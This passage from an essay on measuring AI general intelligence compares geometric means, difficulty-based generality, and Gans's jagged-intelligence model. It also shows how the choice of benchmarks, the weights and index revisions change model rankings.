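Very low scores dominate the geometric mean even when none of them is zero. Fourati also applies the measure to 17 public benchmarks, on which GPT-5.1 has an ordinary average of 58.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 56.5. Their geometric means are about 40 and 42, so the order reverses, mostly because GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens. On a set of hard contest problems, GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.6%. This difference affects the geometric mean as much as the difference between 50% and 80% would.

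The combined score also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. GPT-5's 70 for reasoning is an average of five parts, including a zero for adapting to unstated rules. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean of these parts would be 19. Someone who kept subdividing would eventually find a zero in every ability of every system and every person.

As outside support, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to the model's score of 24 than to its average. But the puzzle results and the 24 are percentages of different things, and they would not have been close if the puzzles had been harder or easier. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 95% on the same puzzles, and nobody would take that as an estimate of its overall generality.

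Fourati is right that an average of 57 hides a complete failure, and recommends publishing the combined measure alongside the average because no single number can fully capture general intelligence. But a reader who has the ten scores can see the failure directly and doesn't need the combined measure.

### Success as tasks get harder

Fourati's measure penalises unevenness between abilities but doesn't allow for some tests being harder than others, so a system can lose points just because one test is very hard. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) instead call a system fully general if it solves all the tasks up to some level of difficulty, even a low one. They treat how high that level is as a separate property, which they call capability.

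To calculate the two, let r(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that the system solves. Plot r(h) against h, and then:

capability = area under the curve r(h)

spread = √(2 × area under the curve h × r(h) − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

The spread is zero when all the successes are packed at the easy end. Suppose that difficulty runs from 0 to 10, with equally many tasks at every level. Three systems that each solve 60% of the tasks can then have very different generality:

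| What the system solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 6, nothing above | 6 | 0 | Infinite |
| 60% of the tasks at every difficulty | 6 | 4.9 | 0.20 |
| Nothing below difficulty 4, everything above | 6 | 6.9 | 0.14 |

The system in the top row is the easiest to work with, because anyone who knows how hard a task is can tell whether the system will manage it. The system in the bottom row fails only on the simplest tasks. Dhar and colleagues complained that an average can't reveal this pattern.

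This measure and Fourati's can rank agents differently. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe two agents that each average 62.5% over six tasks. The first scores 50% or 75% on every task, while the second fails two tasks completely. Fourati's formula would give the first a higher score because its results are more even. The measure based on difficulty rates the second as more general, because that agent does consistently well on easy questions and fails the hard ones, while the first gets every question of one kind wrong, including easy ones.

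They also applied the measure to real test results. In a test of completing letter series, two programs built around arithmetic progressions solved some difficult series but failed simpler ones with other patterns. The programs were very capable but less general than most of the 48 people who took the test. Among 496 people solving mazes, generality had almost no correlation with capability (0.03), so we can't assume that a system that can do harder things is also more general.

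The measure's main weakness is that it needs a scale of difficulty. For 419 programs that identified iris species from flower measurements, the correlation between capability and generality was −0.32 under one definition of difficulty and 0.11 under another. The choice of definition would matter even more with language models. The question about driving to the repair shop is trivial for people, so on a human scale, failing it counts heavily against a model's generality. If testers instead estimated difficulty from how often models fail, the question would count as hard, and the same model would look more general.

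### When users can't see where the errors are

A smooth decline with difficulty helps users only if they can tell which tasks are difficult. Joshua Gans, an economist, considers users who can't. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares an AI system to a bridge whose planks sag more the further apart its supports are. Half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres long, so an engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on long spans, and the average they experience is

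0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Someone who considers spans of up to 6 metres safe would trust the engineer's figure and be wrong. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

In Gans's full model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the correct answers at randomly scattered points. It estimates the answers between those points, and its errors are largest in the middle of long gaps. The gap around a randomly chosen task is on average twice as long as the average gap. More training might add points, which would shrink the gaps but leave this ratio unchanged. Similarly, on a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, people spend 80% of the walk on the longer spans, and they would still do so if extra supports cut every span in half. This would explain why surprising failures continue even when average performance improves.

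Gans offers a theory but doesn't measure real models. The difference between 5 and 6.8 also arises only because the engineer counts spans while the walker covers metres. A benchmark with tasks in the same proportions as users bring them would give the right average. Benchmarks probably don't do this, but test designers could fix that.

Even when a model's average score is accurate, the model's value depends on whether anyone knows where its errors fall. Suppose that a model gets 90 of 100 tasks right, each success saves an hour, and each error takes 12 hours to fix. A user who gives the model all 100 tasks loses 30 hours overall. If all ten errors fall among 20 tasks that the user can recognise in advance, the user can do those 20 without the model and save 80 hours on the rest, even though the model's score is still 90%.

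### The same model on different tests

All these formulas take the choice of tests as given, except for Legg and Hutter's. That choice can matter more than the formula. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these percentages, among many others:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 97.6 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (jobs at a command line) | 57.9 | 37.3 | 55.8 |
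| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, with tools) | 57.2 | Not given | 65.0 |
| AutomationBench (automating work processes) | 41.4 | 18.1 | 31.4 |

If FrontierMath has 80% of the weight and AutomationBench 20%, Astra averages 86. With the weights swapped, it averages 53.

Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, because test designers decide how hard to make each test. Astra's scores of 97.6% in mathematics and 41.4% on AutomationBench therefore don't show that it is worse at automation than at mathematics. Its 41.4% is the best AutomationBench result in OpenAI's table, and more than double that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing each result with that of skilled people would give the percentages a common meaning, but most benchmarks don't include people's scores. Ranking the models on each test is easier, but it discards the size of their leads.

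Artificial Analysis averages several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. It regularly replaces tests that have become too easy, and the results can change a lot. OpenAI's table includes values from version 4.1.1 of the index, and Artificial Analysis published version 4.3 soon afterwards:

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 |
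| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 |

Astra's score fell by eight points, but it rose from fourth in this group to a tie for first. Its lead over Sol grew from 0.3 points, hardly enough to justify paying more for it, to 6 points, which Artificial Analysis reported as one of the main results. The newer index includes harder tests, such as GDP.pdf and a version of AutomationBench with private questions. Astra led on GDP.pdf and, in OpenAI's table, on the original AutomationBench, so its rise isn't surprising.

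Both versions are valid. The newer one gives more weight to office work, and a buyer who wants help with mathematics might reasonably prefer a different mix. But comparing scores across versions can mislead. According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, GPT-5.2 led version 4.0, an average of ten benchmarks, with a score of 51. A graph showing that score next to Astra's 53 from the newer version would wrongly suggest that the best models had barely improved.

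### What a single number is good for

Single scores are still useful. Someone who wants to know how fast AI is improving can't compare hundreds of models on dozens of benchmarks by eye. The Epoch Capabilities Index makes the comparison possible, even for models tested on different benchmarks. Scores on most benchmarks also rise and fall together, so one number loses less information about a model than it would if the benchmarks were unrelated.

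Averaging also reduces the effect of luck, so an average is often more reliable than any of the individual test scores, as long as people use it for questions about the whole set of tests.

A published formula also has an advantage over an expert's overall impression, because critics can change the weights and see how the score changes. I could calculate the effect of replacing GPT-5's zero only because Fourati published the formula and Hendrycks and colleagues published the scores.

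Index makers can partly solve the problem of changing versions by running a group of older models on the new tests. Statisticians use the same method for price indices. When they replace the goods in a shopping basket, they price both the old and the new basket for the same period and use the overlap to join the two series. The table above suggests that the join between index versions would be rough, since the five models' values fell by different amounts, from 8 to 14 points.

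### Profiles, several floors and weights for a purpose

Separate scores are more useful than a combined score for choosing a model for a job. When AGI Society assessed the claim that Astra was AGI, it set Astra's results beside a long list of proposed tests of general intelligence and did not calculate a total. This made it obvious that nobody had run some of the tests on Astra, which an average would have hidden.

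A profile can still lead to a verdict if it has minimum scores. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a scale of autonomy whose main result is a list of scores for different families of tasks, such as reasoning, memory and tool use. Each level of the scale has a separate minimum for each family, and a system has to meet all of them, even when testers moderately change the tasks. Separate minimums are better than one minimum for all families because an assistant may need near-perfect memory for instructions but only passable hearing.

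Chojecki doesn't say where the floors should be set, and the paper includes no data. The score for each family is the worst result across its sets of tests. Adding another set can lower that score but never raise it, so the most thoroughly tested system may look the weakest.

Reporting a count at several floors avoids having to defend one of them. For GPT-5, the counts are:

| Floor | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
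|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities that reach it | 9 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Readers can look up how many abilities reach the minimum score they care about. The average can also be calculated from these counts. Plotting the share of abilities that reach each minimum from 0 to 100 gives a line with an area of exactly 57 under it, which is the average score. The average therefore gives every possible minimum equal weight, which is a strange assumption for someone with a particular job in mind.

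Such a person can set the weights themselves. For proofreading, an editor might give 50% to reading and writing, 30% to general knowledge and 20% to retrieving memories accurately, and GPT-5 would score 85. For a personal assistant who deals with the same clients every week, the weights might be 40% for storing memories and 20% each for working memory, retrieval, and reading and writing. GPT-5 would score 36. Prunty and colleagues' suitability formula multiplies abilities instead of adding them, and would give GPT-5 zero for the second job.

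The two approaches combine well. The British driving test allows up to 15 minor faults, but one serious fault means failure. An employer could similarly set floors for the few abilities that a job requires, then use a weighted average to choose among the models that meet them. For the assistant's job, a floor of even 10 for memory storage would rule out GPT-5 as tested, however skilled it was at calculus.
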